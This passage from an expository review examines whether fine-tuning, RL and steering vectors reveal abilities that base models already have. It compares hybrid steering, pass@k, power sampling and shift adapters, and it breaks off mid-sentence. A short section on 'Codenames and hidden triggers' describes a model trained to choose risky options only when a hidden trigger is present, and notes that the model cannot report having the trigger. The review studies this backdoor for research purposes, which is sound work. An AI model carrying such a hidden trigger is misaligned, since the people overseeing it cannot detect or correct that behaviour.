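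These results call for caution because Ward and colleagues studied only one pair of models and measured backtracking by the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". Compared with GPT-4o's labels, this measure had an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms, with 100% as perfect) of 64% without steering and 54% under the strongest steering. When the researchers read the flagged sentences, they judged about 83% to be real backtracking. A base model could also reconsider an answer without using either word. The direction is also active in many contexts unrelated to backtracking, and the distilled model sometimes backtracks without it. Ward and colleagues think the direction represents some more abstract concept and is one of several signals that the distilled model combines.

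The feature is not new on the lenient reading of the criterion, because the base model computes the direction, at least while reading the distilled model's text. It is new on the strict reading, because the base model does not use the direction to backtrack. Fine-tuning supplied the link between the activation and the behaviour. A direction that the base model cannot use to backtrack is at most part of the ability to backtrack, so *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey of research on reasoning models, goes too far in taking the result to imply that base models inherently have certain reasoning abilities.

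### A hybrid of two models

Ward and colleagues added one constant vector, while Venhoff and colleagues switched between several vectors during a solution and used the reasoning model to determine when to apply each one. The figures here come from the ICML 2026 version of the Venhoff paper, which covers nine pairs of models.

The researchers first sorted each reasoning model's sentences into types. Each model answered about 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test that spans many subjects, and the researchers averaged its activations over each sentence. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these averages. The versions they used had only 5 to 15 directions, at most three of which could be active for any sentence. Another language model read the sentences that activated each direction most strongly and gave the direction a category name, such as "Problem Decomposition" or "Performing Calculations".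 When the researchers retrained one autoencoder from five different random starts, 93% of its categories matched on average.

Next, they trained one vector per category in the base model. The base model read the reasoning model's solutions, and at each token the researchers checked whether its top prediction matched what the reasoning model had written. Where it did not, they adjusted the vector for the current category until the base model was more likely to predict the reasoning model's token. The steered activation is

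h + α(h, c) · v_c,

where h is the base model's activation, c is the category, v_c is the category's vector, and α is a strength that a small trained network calculates from h. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 15 such vectors would have about 23,000 entries, while the first layer of the network that sets α has about 786,000 weights. Most of the trained numbers therefore control how strongly to steer.

On a new problem, both models predict the next token from the text so far. If their predictions match, the hybrid outputs that token. If they differ, the autoencoder assigns the reasoning model's activations to a category, and the base model generates the next token with that category's vector added.

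In one example, the task is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| for real numbers a, b and c such that ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 whenever x is between 0 and 1. The base model answered incorrectly. The hybrid first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, and reached the correct answer of 17. The researchers steered about 12% of the hybrid's tokens.

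### What the hybrid recovers

Three of the nine reasoning models started from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which makes them the easiest to compare. These are their scores on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | R | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% | 12% |
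| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% | 23% |
| QwQ-32B | Demonstrations, then RL | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% | 23% |

In the first row, steering closed 20.7 points of a 34.7-point gap, so R is about 60%. The gaps in the other two rows are slightly larger, but steering closed only 5.4 points of each, so a small denominator can't explain the contrast between RL and distillation at this size.

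Across three mathematics benchmarks, recovery averaged about 76% for the four RL-trained pairs. Venhoff and colleagues give 11% for distillation, but the four purely distilled pairs in their results average about 8.5%, and the figure reaches 11% only if QwQ-32B is included. The two smallest models and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, raise the 76% average considerably. On the two harder benchmarks, recovery in the 7B and 32B RL pairs was between 49% and 60%, which leaves a large part of the gap unexplained.

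The researchers steered between about 5% and 12% of tokens in the RL pairs and between 12% and 24% in the distilled ones. They also removed parts of the method in two RL pairs, the 1.5B and the 32B, where the full hybrid recovered about 77% on average over GSM8K and MATH500:

- With a randomly chosen category at each position, recovery fell to between 20% and 28%.
- With random directions of the same length in place of the trained vectors, it fell to −28% and −13%.
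- With both the directions and the categories random, so that only the trained strengths remained, it was −8% and −1%.
- With steering at random positions, it was −8% in the small pair and 28% in the large one.

The trained directions matter, since steering with random ones made the base model perform worse than no steering. The choice of category also matters, but steering at the right positions with the wrong categories still gave about a quarter to a third of the full effect.

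The Llama pair that Ward and colleagues studied is one of the four distilled pairs, and the hybrid recovered almost nothing there (−3%, 1% and −6% on the three benchmarks). Neither an extracted vector nor a set of trained ones was enough to give base Llama what distillation gave it. But the two results agree only loosely, because one team counted backtracking words while the other measured accuracy, and the hybrid steered this pair most often toward restating the question. The two teams also share two members and a general approach.

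### Does RL teach when, and distillation how?

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms that its base model already has, whereas distillation changes the mechanisms themselves. This is plausible because RL trains a model on its own solutions, while a teacher's solutions may rely on steps that the student can't perform. But the experiment only partly supports the claim about RL, and it supports the claim about distillation even less.

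The main difficulty with the first half is that the trained reasoning model runs alongside the base model, reading every token of the solution and signalling where the base model is about to depart from what the reasoning model would have written. Deciding that a calculation needs checking may require noticing that something has gone wrong, which is a good part of reasoning. A hybrid that gets this judgement from a second model can't show that the base model would manage without it. The researchers also trained the vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's tokens, so the vectors may contain some of what RL taught. A vector trained by RL on the base model's own answers would not need a second model at run time.

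Venhoff and colleagues argue that so few steered tokens cannot carry enough information to produce correct answers. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, show how much a few tokens can do. They took Qwen3-4B-Base and a version that they had trained with RL, and tested both on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. In one experiment, the base model wrote the solution except where the two models' top choices differed, and there the researchers inserted the RL model's token. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered about 91% of the gain:

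| Condition | Accuracy | R |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| As above, with the base model's own top token wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% | 51% |
| RL model's token wherever the two models disagree | 18.4% | 91% |
| RL model | 19.3% | 100% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | −59% |

*Sparse but Critical* (2026) describes a similar exchange in both directions, with RL tokens inserted into the base model's text and base tokens into the RL model's. These exchanges don't test whether RL created anything new, because the RL model supplies the tokens inserted into the base model's text. They do show that steering only a few tokens can still be a strong intervention, since each inserted token changes everything the base model writes afterwards. With the RL model's tokens, the base model's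 solutions grew from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200, close to the RL model's average.

The third row of the table comes close to isolating timing, because the RL model determines where to intervene but the base model supplies the token. This added only 1.5 points to the effect of the opening word, while using the RL model's tokens added another 3.7, so in this pair the choice of token mattered more than the choice of position. The result doesn't refute Venhoff and colleagues, whose reasoning model also selects a type of step, and the failure of the "Wait" rule fits their view that timing matters. But most of the replacements had little to do with recognisable reasoning behaviours. In a sample of successful solutions, about 75% were ordinary changes of wording, and "Wait" and similar words made up less than 3%. Zhang and colleagues propose a more direct test, which they did not run. It would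 keep only the reflective replacements, at the positions the RL model chooses, and compare them with a rule that inserts the same words equally often.

Venhoff and colleagues concede that poorly trained vectors could explain the low recovery for distilled models. In the 14B distilled pair, two categories, "Problem Restatement" and "Metacognitive Markers", accounted for 99% of the steering on MATH500. Steering that relies almost entirely on two categories can elicit few kinds of reasoning from the hybrid, whatever the base model is capable of.

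The two groups of models also differ in more than their training method. The distilled models were trained to imitate R1, which itself had RL training and has a distinctive, discursive style. The RL-trained models developed from their own base models' output and differ from them on fewer tokens, so the vectors had less to reproduce. The steered reasoning steps differ too. In the smallest RL pair, about 64% of the steering on MATH500 was for manipulating algebra and stating the answer, which a base model can be expected to do already. The hybrid's performance may therefore reflect how far a reasoning model has moved from its base as much as what kind of change it underwent. Researchers could separate the two by comparing an RL-trained and a distilled model that have moved equally far from the same base model.

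The base model and the hybrid received only the question, while the reasoning models were also told to reason step by step. Some of the gap may therefore come from the prompt, and a suitable instruction might close part of it without steering.

### Repeated sampling as a baseline

If the base model sometimes solves a problem without help, steering may only be making a rare success common. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

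1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and RL raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. With one attempt at each problem, average accuracy rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the RL model solves only A.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared RL-trained models from several families with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. For the programming and visual problems, the starting models had already had instruction training. On one benchmark, a 32B base model led its RL-trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. The base models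 could also solve nearly all the problems that the RL-trained models could solve.

Distillation had a different effect. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B did much better than its base model no matter how many attempts the researchers allowed. This result supports the contrast Venhoff and colleagues draw, and it can't be due to badly trained steering vectors because it doesn't involve steering. But it comes from a single distilled model.

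One weakness of pass@k as a test of novelty is that a model can guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would solve about 23% of the problems given 256 attempts at each. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to problems it solved less than 5% of the time. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 GSM8K problems and for five of six AIME problems, with one ambiguous case left out. The base model also gave a high probability to the RL model's solutions, but they checked this on only two AIME problems.

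Another weakness is that pass@k relies on an answer key. Picking a correct attempt out of 256 takes up to 8 bits of information, which come from the key and not from the base model. A model that gets the right answer once in 256 attempts but can't recognise it lacks an ability that a model which answers correctly on its first attempt has. Pass@k also measures only outputs, so it can show that the base model can produce a correct solution, but not that it uses the same features as the RL model to do so.

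### Better sampling without an answer key

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, did not use an answer key. Their method, power sampling, draws whole solutions from the distribution p(x)^α, rescaled to sum to one, where p(x) is the base model's probability of solution x. They set α to 4, which greatly favours solutions that are already likely under the base model.

Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token choice separately. Suppose token a leads to one continuation with total probability 0.4, while token b leads to two with total probability 0.3 each. With an exponent of 4, lowering the temperature compares 0.4⁴ with 0.6⁴ at the first token and picks b about 84% of the time. Power sampling compares 0.4⁴ with 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴ and picks a about 61% of the time, because a leads to the most likely complete solution.

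Nobody can compute p(x)⁴ for every possible solution, so Karan and Du approximate it. The model writes a block of text, then repeatedly rewrites everything after a randomly chosen earlier point. The algorithm keeps each rewrite with a probability that depends on how likely the new version is compared with the old one, corrected for how likely the model was to propose each. This takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) made the method up to 12.6 times faster by concentrating the rewrites where the model is uncertain, with similar or better accuracy on the same base model.

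With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary sampling solved 49.6% of MATH500, power sampling 74.8% and the RL-trained version 78.5%. Power sampling therefore closed 87% of the gap between ordinary sampling and the RL-trained version, though it contains no information about mathematics and only favors likely text. It can't have supplied the ability, so this is stronger evidence than the hybrid offers. However, lowering the temperature alone raised the score to 69.0%, and power sampling closed 61% of the remaining gap.

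Zhang and colleagues gained much less from the same method, power sampling. They compared it with a base model already sampled at a low temperature, and on MATH500 it recovered 18% to 27% of the RL gain in three pairs. It did not consistently improve scores on the AIME problems. On the 2024 problems, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 9.6% with power sampling and 10.0% without it, compared with 23.1% for the RL model. The sampler may partly explain this, since the share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%. On current evidence, preferring likely text accounts for much of the RL gain on moderately hard problems but little of it on hard ones.

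### Can RL go beyond the base model?

Yue and colleagues took the base model's lead at high k as evidence that RLVR creates no new reasoning. Several papers from 2026 dispute this inference, though most don't dispute the measurements. RL could teach a model to solve new problems while making it forget more old ones, so the total number it solves would fall even though it had learned something.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains how training can make a model forget how to solve problems that the base model solves only occasionally. If every sampled attempt at such a problem fails, the problem provides almost no training signal, while updates from other problems keep shifting the model toward the approaches it already uses most. The rare correct approach can disappear before training has reinforced it often enough.

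*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) looked for gains behind the losses by tracking only the problems that the base model initially failed to solve. During ordinary RL training, a non-trivial share of these became solvable within 256 attempts. The base model would probably have solved some of them anyway in a second batch of samples, a possibility the paper examines separately. In a further experiment that doesn't depend on this selection, the researchers restricted training updates to problems with no correct answers in eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks. This fits the view in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) that RL may unlock new behaviour near the edge of what a base model can do, though that survey considers the debate unresolved.

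The token exchange gives another reason not to judge RL by the RL model's own coverage. At 256 attempts, Qwen3-4B-Base and its RL version each solved about 61% of the AIME problems, while the base model with the RL model's tokens inserted solved 67.5%. The RL model's token choices were evidently useful even though its own output had become too uniform to benefit from them. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that RL created solutions the base model could not reach, and the combined model's lead over the base model could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval just includes zero.

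Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, inserted mistakes into solutions and trained probes to detect them from the model's activations at 13 points in RL training. The probes' AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, so training did not noticeably change how well the activations separated sound steps from faulty ones. Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. But the model had little room to improve, and its single-attempt accuracy rose by only about three points, so a large internal change was unlikely anyway. The probes also can't show whether training changed how the model uses the information about mistakes.

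*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how both sides could be partly right. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, independently, it will succeed about once in 1,250 attempts, so 256 attempts would probably all fail. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the whole solution succeeds 36% of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that was out of reach in practice. Whether RL has created a new feature then depends on whether "feature" means the single step or the ability to carry out all 20.

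## If one trained constant vector reproduces fine-tuning, was the ability already there?

Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid switched between several vectors and relied on a second model to decide when. A stricter intervention adds the same trained vector b to every input x, so that a layer's output changes from h(x) to

h(x) + b.

If the steered model answers "Paris" to one question and "Rome" to another, the frozen model must have computed the difference, because the vector was the same both times.

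The same vector b can have different effects on different inputs. When b is small, adding it to the activation h(x) changes the later layers' output by approximately J(h(x)) · b, where J(h(x)) is the matrix of those layers' derivatives at h(x) and differs between inputs. LoRA is less informative about whether this variation comes from the base model. It adds BA · z(x), where z(x) is the input to the weight matrix. This term already varies with x, so fine-tuning may have supplied some of the variation.

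### Splitting a fine-tuning update in two

Gröger and colleagues first measured how much of a trained LoRA acts like a constant vector. Writing ΔW for BA and μ for the average of z(x) over many inputs, they split what LoRA adds at each weight matrix:

ΔW z(x) = ΔW μ + ΔW (z(x) − μ).

The shared part, ΔW μ, is the same for every input. The input-specific part, ΔW (z(x) − μ), averages to zero.

The size of each part is a poor guide to its importance. Suppose LoRA adds (10, 1) to half of the inputs and (10, −1) to the other half. The shared part is (10, 0) and accounts for 99% of the average squared length. But if the task is to tell the two kinds of input apart, everything useful is in the remaining 1%. The researchers therefore ran each adapted model with only one part and measured how much of the LoRA's gain remained.

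They did this for 18 models of up to 27 billion parameters, on 17 tasks and nine behaviours. The tasks have labelled answers and include sorting news articles by topic and answering medical exam questions. The behaviours are four traits (answering in French, as a pirate, as a grumpy critic or in bullet points), three transformations (such as returning the input's last word) and two arbitrary maps (a cipher and a lookup table).

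| Benchmarks | Gain kept by the shared part alone | Gain kept without the shared part |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
| Traits | 88% | 33% |
| Transformations | 92% | 57% |
| Cipher | 84% | 33% |
| Lookup table | 64% | 19% |

On the tasks, the two figures add up to far more than 100% because either part alone can produce most of the gain. The 85% therefore shows that a constant vector at each matrix is nearly enough to produce the gain, but not that the LoRA depends on that vector. Which part keeps more of the gain also depends on how the researchers estimate μ. The table uses averages at the last prompt token, just before the model answers. With averages over all prompt positions, the shared part alone kept 70% of the gain on the tasks and the input-specific part alone kept 93%, which reverses their order in the table.

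Gröger and colleagues also report that LoRA moves the activations in nearly the same direction for every input, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 on the tasks. A LoRA with random weights reached 0.84, so most of this alignment doesn't come from what the model learned. It probably arises because a model's activations share a large component across inputs.

### Training the constant vector directly

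The researchers then trained constant vectors from scratch. Their "shift adapter" has one vector per layer, which they add at every token position. It has far fewer trainable numbers than a rank-8 LoRA. These are the average accuracies over the 17 tasks:

| Models | Unadapted | Shift adapter | Rank-8 LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.620 | 0.746 | 0.745 | 0.718 |
| The three with no instruction tuning | 0.592 | 0.748 | 0.743 | 0.707 |

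The trained vector recovers about 100% of LoRA's improvement, and the two methods tend to fix the same mistakes. Of the questions that one method newly answered correctly, the other also newly answered 82% correctly, compared with 51% if each method's new correct answers had fallen on random questions. Full fine-tuning did worse than either, but it ran for the same 500 training steps as LoRA, and a longer or better-tuned run might have closed the gap.

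Fourteen of the 18 models had full instruction tuning and a fifteenth had only supervised instruction training, so success in those models does not show that an ability comes from pretraining. The second row of the table covers the other three, the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B. In these, the shared part of the LoRA alone kept 85% of the task gain, and the LoRA without it kept 59%, so the result does not depend on instruction tuning. As with refusal, though, chat-like text in the pretraining data may have helped.

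How impressive this is depends on what the models had to learn. Accuracy rose from 51% to 98% on DBpedia and from 64% to 90% on AG News, which both ask for an article's topic. These two tasks account for about a third of the average gain. Accuracy rose by only two points on school science questions and by three or four on medical ones. A model that recognises an article's topic can still score badly if it doesn't know which labels the test expects. If much of the gain came from learning the labels and the answer format, it is unsurprising that a constant vector was enough and that LoRA could add nothing further.

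The traits are an even easier case. The researchers produced the training answers by giving the same model a system prompt, such as an instruction to answer as a pirate, then trained the vector to reproduce those answers without the prompt. The model could therefore already express these traits before the vector was trained. A harder test would use an ability that the base model cannot already have.

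### A table that the base model cannot contain

The lookup table assigns an arbitrary word to each letter, and the model must answer with the word for the first letter of its input. The cipher replaces the first letter according to an arbitrary substitution. Because the researchers made up both rules, no model could have learned them in pretraining. Yet trained constant vectors reached 86% accuracy on the lookup table and 80% on the cipher.

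A small example shows how a constant vector can store a table. Suppose that a later layer has one neuron for each letter i, with output

max(0, xᵢ + bᵢ − 1),

where xᵢ is 1 if the input begins with that letter and 0 otherwise, and bᵢ is one entry of the added vector. If bᵢ is 1 for A and 0 for B, the neuron for A responds whenever the input begins with A, and the neuron for B never responds. The vector is the same for every input, but it holds one fact about each letter, and the input determines which fact affects the output.

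Gröger and colleagues found a similar split between the instruction and the entries in ten real models. They trained 24 shift adapters on different tables with the same 50 keys and averaged them, which should cancel the individual entries and leave the instruction to look something up. They then kept this average in place while training another vector on the entries of a new table. With only the average added, the model invented an entry in 98% of its answers, and with only the entry vector, it wrote ordinary text. When they combined the average with another table's entry vector, the model returned words from that other table 99% of the time.

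The frozen model computes every difference between answers, as the argument for constant vectors requires, but the information behind those differences can come from the vector. In these experiments, the base model recognised the first letter and retrieved the matching entry, while the vector supplied the entries (a single shift adapter can hold about 200). A constant vector that reproduces fine-tuning therefore doesn't show by itself that the base model already had everything the behaviour needs.

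### Codenames and hidden triggers

A similar mixture of old and new appears in out-of-context reasoning, in which a fine-tuned model draws a conclusion that isn't in any single training example. For instance, a model trained on the distances and directions between "City 12345" and known cities can then identify City 12345 as Tokyo and answer questions about it. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) reproduced what looks like a substantial new inference with steering vectors in Gemma 3 12B.

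The researchers first trained LoRAs on a single layer and recorded the vector each one added at 40 token positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. These vectors nearly all lay along one line. The researchers then trained vectors directly, and these did at least as well as LoRA on the tests about cities, numerical functions and risky choices. They explain this with what they call a "fuzzy hypothesis", that the base model already represents concepts such as Tokyo or risk and has circuits that use them, so training only has to push the activations towards the right concept.

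For the cities and functions, the researchers added the vector only at the tokens of the codename, so they decided where it applied. The vector then adds a single new link between an arbitrary name and a concept that the model already has.

The evidence for the concept's role is indirect. If the vector simply turned "City 12345" into "London", it should resemble the difference between the model's activations on the two names. The trained vectors had very low similarity to it, and they differed considerably between training runs. Evidently, many vectors can produce the same behaviour, so finding one that works does not show which of the base model's features it acts on.

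A constant vector can also produce conditional behaviour. In another task, Wang and colleagues trained the model to choose risky options when the prompt contained a trigger and safe options otherwise. They added the vector at the last token whether or not the trigger was present, and the model still chose correctly in nearly all new examples. When they restored the last token's original attention queries, which determine what it takes from earlier tokens, the trigger stopped working. The vector seems to change those queries so that the frozen attention layers pick up the trigger. However, neither the vector nor LoRA enabled the model to report that it had a trigger, so it failed at out-of-context reasoning on this task. All these results come from one model.

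### Does success on new inputs reveal an old ability?

Gröger and colleagues know that a vector can store information. To try to account for this, they classify an ability as actualised rather than memorised if the model succeeds on inputs absent from training.

The researchers tested the rule by training on very few examples. A shift adapter trained on eight examples of the lookup table, covering eight of the 26 letters, answered 28% of new prompts that began with one of those letters and 0.1% of prompts that began with any other. On the traits, training on eight examples gave 59% of the gain from 80 examples, measured on new instructions. The researchers also averaged three adapters trained on separate sets of eight examples. In that comparison, the average kept 59% of the gain on the traits, and a single adapter kept 47%. On the lookup table, the average kept 7% and a single adapter 10%.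 This is good evidence that the adapters learned something general about French or pirates, but learned particular entries of the lookup table.

Another of their experiments challenges the rule. They gave four models lists of made-up words and trained shift adapters to choose one of three answers. In one version of the task, an arbitrary table assigned an answer to each possible first letter. After training on 10,000 lists, the adapters scored 100% in all four models on lists made up entirely of words that had not appeared in training. Taken literally, the rule implies that the base models already had this ability, but they could not have known an arbitrary table.

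The contradiction disappears if "new input" means a new key rather than a new piece of text. The words were new, but they began with letters that had already appeared in training. To apply the rule correctly, an experimenter must know which property determines the answer and hold out some of its values. That property is easy to identify in an artificial table but much harder to identify in an ordinary task. DBpedia, for example, has 14 topics, and training covers all of them. A vector could store the expected label for each topic and succeed on any new article, as long as the base model recognises the topic.

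Success on new inputs would also not show that the model already had the ability if a constant vector could act as a program for the frozen layers. A computer can run a newly installed program on data it has never seen. The experiment with made-up words suggests that constant vectors have limited power to act this way. For two of its rules, the answer was the remainder after dividing the number of letters or vowels by three. The shift adapters stayed near chance on both. On the vowel rule, where chance is 33%, a rank-64 LoRA reached 55% in one model and 52% in another.

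The researchers could predict these failures before any adaptation by fitting a linear classifier to the base model's activations and checking whether it could recover the right answer. The classifier succeeded for the three rules that the shift adapters learned and failed for the letter and vowel rules and for random labels. This fits the view that a constant vector draws on distinctions the base model already makes. But the classifier learned the arbitrary table from its own training, so its success on that rule shows only that the base model represents the first letter.

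The base model computes the feature, which is the first letter, and adaptation lets the model use it by linking each letter to an answer. That link is new under the strict reading of the criterion, although the feature counts as old under the lenient reading. The same could be true of any task where training teaches the model which answer goes with which category.

### When the vector fails and LoRA succeeds

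If constant vectors could reproduce every successful fine-tune, the test would tell researchers nothing. An experiment on OLMo-2-7B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its pretraining, provides a clear negative result. Gröger and colleagues tried to make early checkpoints answer questions in languages with their own non-Latin scripts, such as Thai and Bengali. They trained a separate adapter for each of 42 scripts on 160 answers from the finished instruction-tuned model, then counted the scripts that appeared in most of 40 new answers. The ranges below cover three training runs:

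| Method | After 9 billion tokens | After 105 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-8 LoRA | 40–42 | 42 |
| Shared part of that LoRA alone | 0 | 37–40 |
| That LoRA without its shared part | 0 | 0 |
| Shift adapter | 7–8 | 38–41 |
| Two examples in the prompt | 6–13 | 17–21 |
| Random vector of the same length | 0 | 0 |

If a behaviour counts as new when trained constant vectors fail to reproduce it, most of these behaviours are new at the early checkpoint but not at the later one, although the fine-tuning data were the same. The change was gradual. In a separate series of runs, shift adapters produced 6 scripts at 9 billion tokens, 22 at 21 billion, 32 at 68 billion and 41 at 105 billion. In Pythia-12B, a model from another developer, LoRA also succeeded at the first checkpoint and the vectors only later.

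The researchers conclude that the ability a constant vector can bring out formed between 9 and 105 billion tokens of training. Failing to find such a vector at the early checkpoint would be weak evidence, because a better-trained shift adapter might have worked. They rely instead on the LoRA itself, whose shared part produced nothing at that checkpoint.

This argument is not conclusive either, because a LoRA may use its input-specific part even when a suitable constant vector exists. In the paper's own Mistral 7B results, the shared part of the LoRA kept only 47% of the gain across the traits and transformations, but a shift adapter trained directly reached 97% of LoRA's gain on the traits and 92% on the transformations. For OLMo, the case depends on several failures together. Changing the learning rate did not help the shift adapter at 9 billion tokens, and starting its training from a vector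 extracted from examples produced at most two scripts.

What LoRA added at 9 billion tokens is also uncertain. The score measures whether an answer is in the right script and isn't too short or repetitive, but not whether it is correct. It seems unlikely that 160 answers could teach a model Thai from nothing, and the model could already produce some of the scripts when given two examples in the prompt. The early checkpoint may have known something of these languages without having a single internal mechanism that a constant vector could trigger. In that case, later pretraining built that mechanism, and "new relative to a constant vector" describes how the model organised its knowledge more than whether it had any.

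### Constant vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can train constant vectors for mathematics without a second model to guide them. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) added one vector per layer and froze everything else. The model wrote 16 solutions to each training problem, and a program checked the final answers. Each solution received a score a = r − r̄, where r is its reward and r̄ is the average reward for that problem. Training adjusted the vectors to make solutions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

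The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. The Llama model was already a chat model, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model specialised for mathematics.

| Model | Untrained, random sampling | Untrained, most likely token | Trained vectors | All weights trained | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3 | 24.8 | 42.9 | 43.8 | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 11.7 | 21.5 | 25.8 | 26.4 | 96% |

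R compares trained and untrained models that both generate answers by random sampling. Always choosing the most likely token instead raised the untrained models' scores by about ten points. With those higher scores as the baseline, R is 95% for Qwen and 88% for Llama. A large share of what the vectors recover, especially in Llama, may therefore be a preference for likely tokens. This fits Karan and Du's finding that a lower temperature alone greatly improved this Qwen model.

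Training a single vector at one well-chosen layer raised Qwen's score to 40.1, achieving 87% of the gain from training all the weights. Even a vector at the last layer, with no later layers to process it, achieved about half of that gain. It mainly raised the probability that the solution would begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt raised the base model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the last-layer vector's gain. An opening word can't supply mathematical knowledge, so Qwen must already have been able to solve these problems but often started its solutions badly. In Llama, the equivalent word was "Step", which had a smaller effect.

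The vector at the second-to-last layer also made "To" more likely, along with words that continue a calculation and symbols that begin a code comment. In Qwen, it worked mostly through the last layer's MLP (the part that processes each token position separately) and left the attention patterns unchanged.

The vectors recover nearly all of the gain without a reasoning model, so these experiments are better evidence than the hybrid is that reinforcement learning can work by selecting what a base model already does. But training all the weights brought Qwen to only about 80% on MATH500, while the 32B reasoning models that Venhoff and colleagues studied score 96% to 98%. A constant vector might recover much less of the gain from those models' longer training.

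Sinii and colleagues also moved the vectors between related models. They scaled the results so that 0 is the receiving model without vectors and 1 is the same model with vectors trained on it:

| Model family | From base to instruction-tuned model | From instruction-tuned to base model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.28 |

Instruction tuning evidently preserved much of what the base model's vectors act on. Vectors from the instruction-tuned models worked less well in the base models, possibly because they rely on something that instruction tuning added or changed. Vectors trained on each base model itself do much better there, so a vector can fail in a base model because it was trained on a different model, even when the base model already has the mathematical ability. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B even lowered the score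 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a scaled result of −0.34.

### A fixed direction with a varying strength

A LoRA of rank 1 lies between a constant vector and an ordinary LoRA. At each weight matrix, it adds

ΔW z = b (a · z),

where a and b are trained vectors and z is the input to the matrix. The direction b is always the same, but the strength a · z depends on the input. Each such component therefore includes a small detector that controls how far, and with which sign, it pushes along its direction. The pairwise cosines that Wang and colleagues measured would not distinguish this from a truly constant vector, because they ignored both length and sign. The researchers therefore also extracted constant vectors from their LoRAs. On the functions task, these matched LoRA in early layers but gave more variable results and generalised less well.

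For reasoning, *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai, 2025) compared a rank-1 LoRA with full fine-tuning, both trained on the same 1,000 solutions by DeepSeek's R1. The base model was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is a chat model.

| Benchmark | Before training | Rank-1 LoRA | Full fine-tuning | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
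| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The AIME figure is imprecise because the contest has only 30 problems. Full fine-tuning gained 11 and the LoRA gained eight, so if the LoRA had solved one more or one fewer, R would have changed by nine percentage points.

This result is compatible with the hybrid's low recovery for distilled models, even though these solutions also came from R1, because the rank-1 LoRA is a much larger intervention. It has 448 components, one for each of seven matrices in each of 64 layers. Its several million trainable parameters equal nearly 0.03% of the model's parameter count. Its detectors also supply some of the timing that the hybrid took from a second model. For example, one component is consistently active on the word "Wait", and others respond to mathematical symbols.

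Ward and colleagues tried using the LoRA's directions as steering vectors, but the results were inconclusive. They had to make the vectors more than 50 times as strong as the LoRA's normal activations to get a noticeable effect, and the model then tended to backtrack a lot. The 73% to 90% recovery therefore shows that a small change to the weights is enough, but not that a constant vector would be. Researchers could test whether a constant vector is enough by replacing the varying strength of each component with its average, as Gröger and colleagues did with their LoRAs. If most of the gain disappeared, the detectors would be an essential part of what fine-tuning supplied.

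## What does adding weight differences to a base model show?

A LoRA is a compact weight difference that training finds directly. Researchers can also take the weight difference between two finished models and add it to a third. Its usual symbol is τ, which earlier stood for the success threshold:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(base).

Adding the weight difference τ to a model with weights θ and the same architecture gives it the weights θ + λτ, where λ scales the difference. Setting λ = 1 adds the whole difference, λ = 0.5 adds every change at half size, and a negative λ subtracts the changes.

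### The full difference only rebuilds the fine-tuned model

If the receiving model is the one that fine-tuning started from, then

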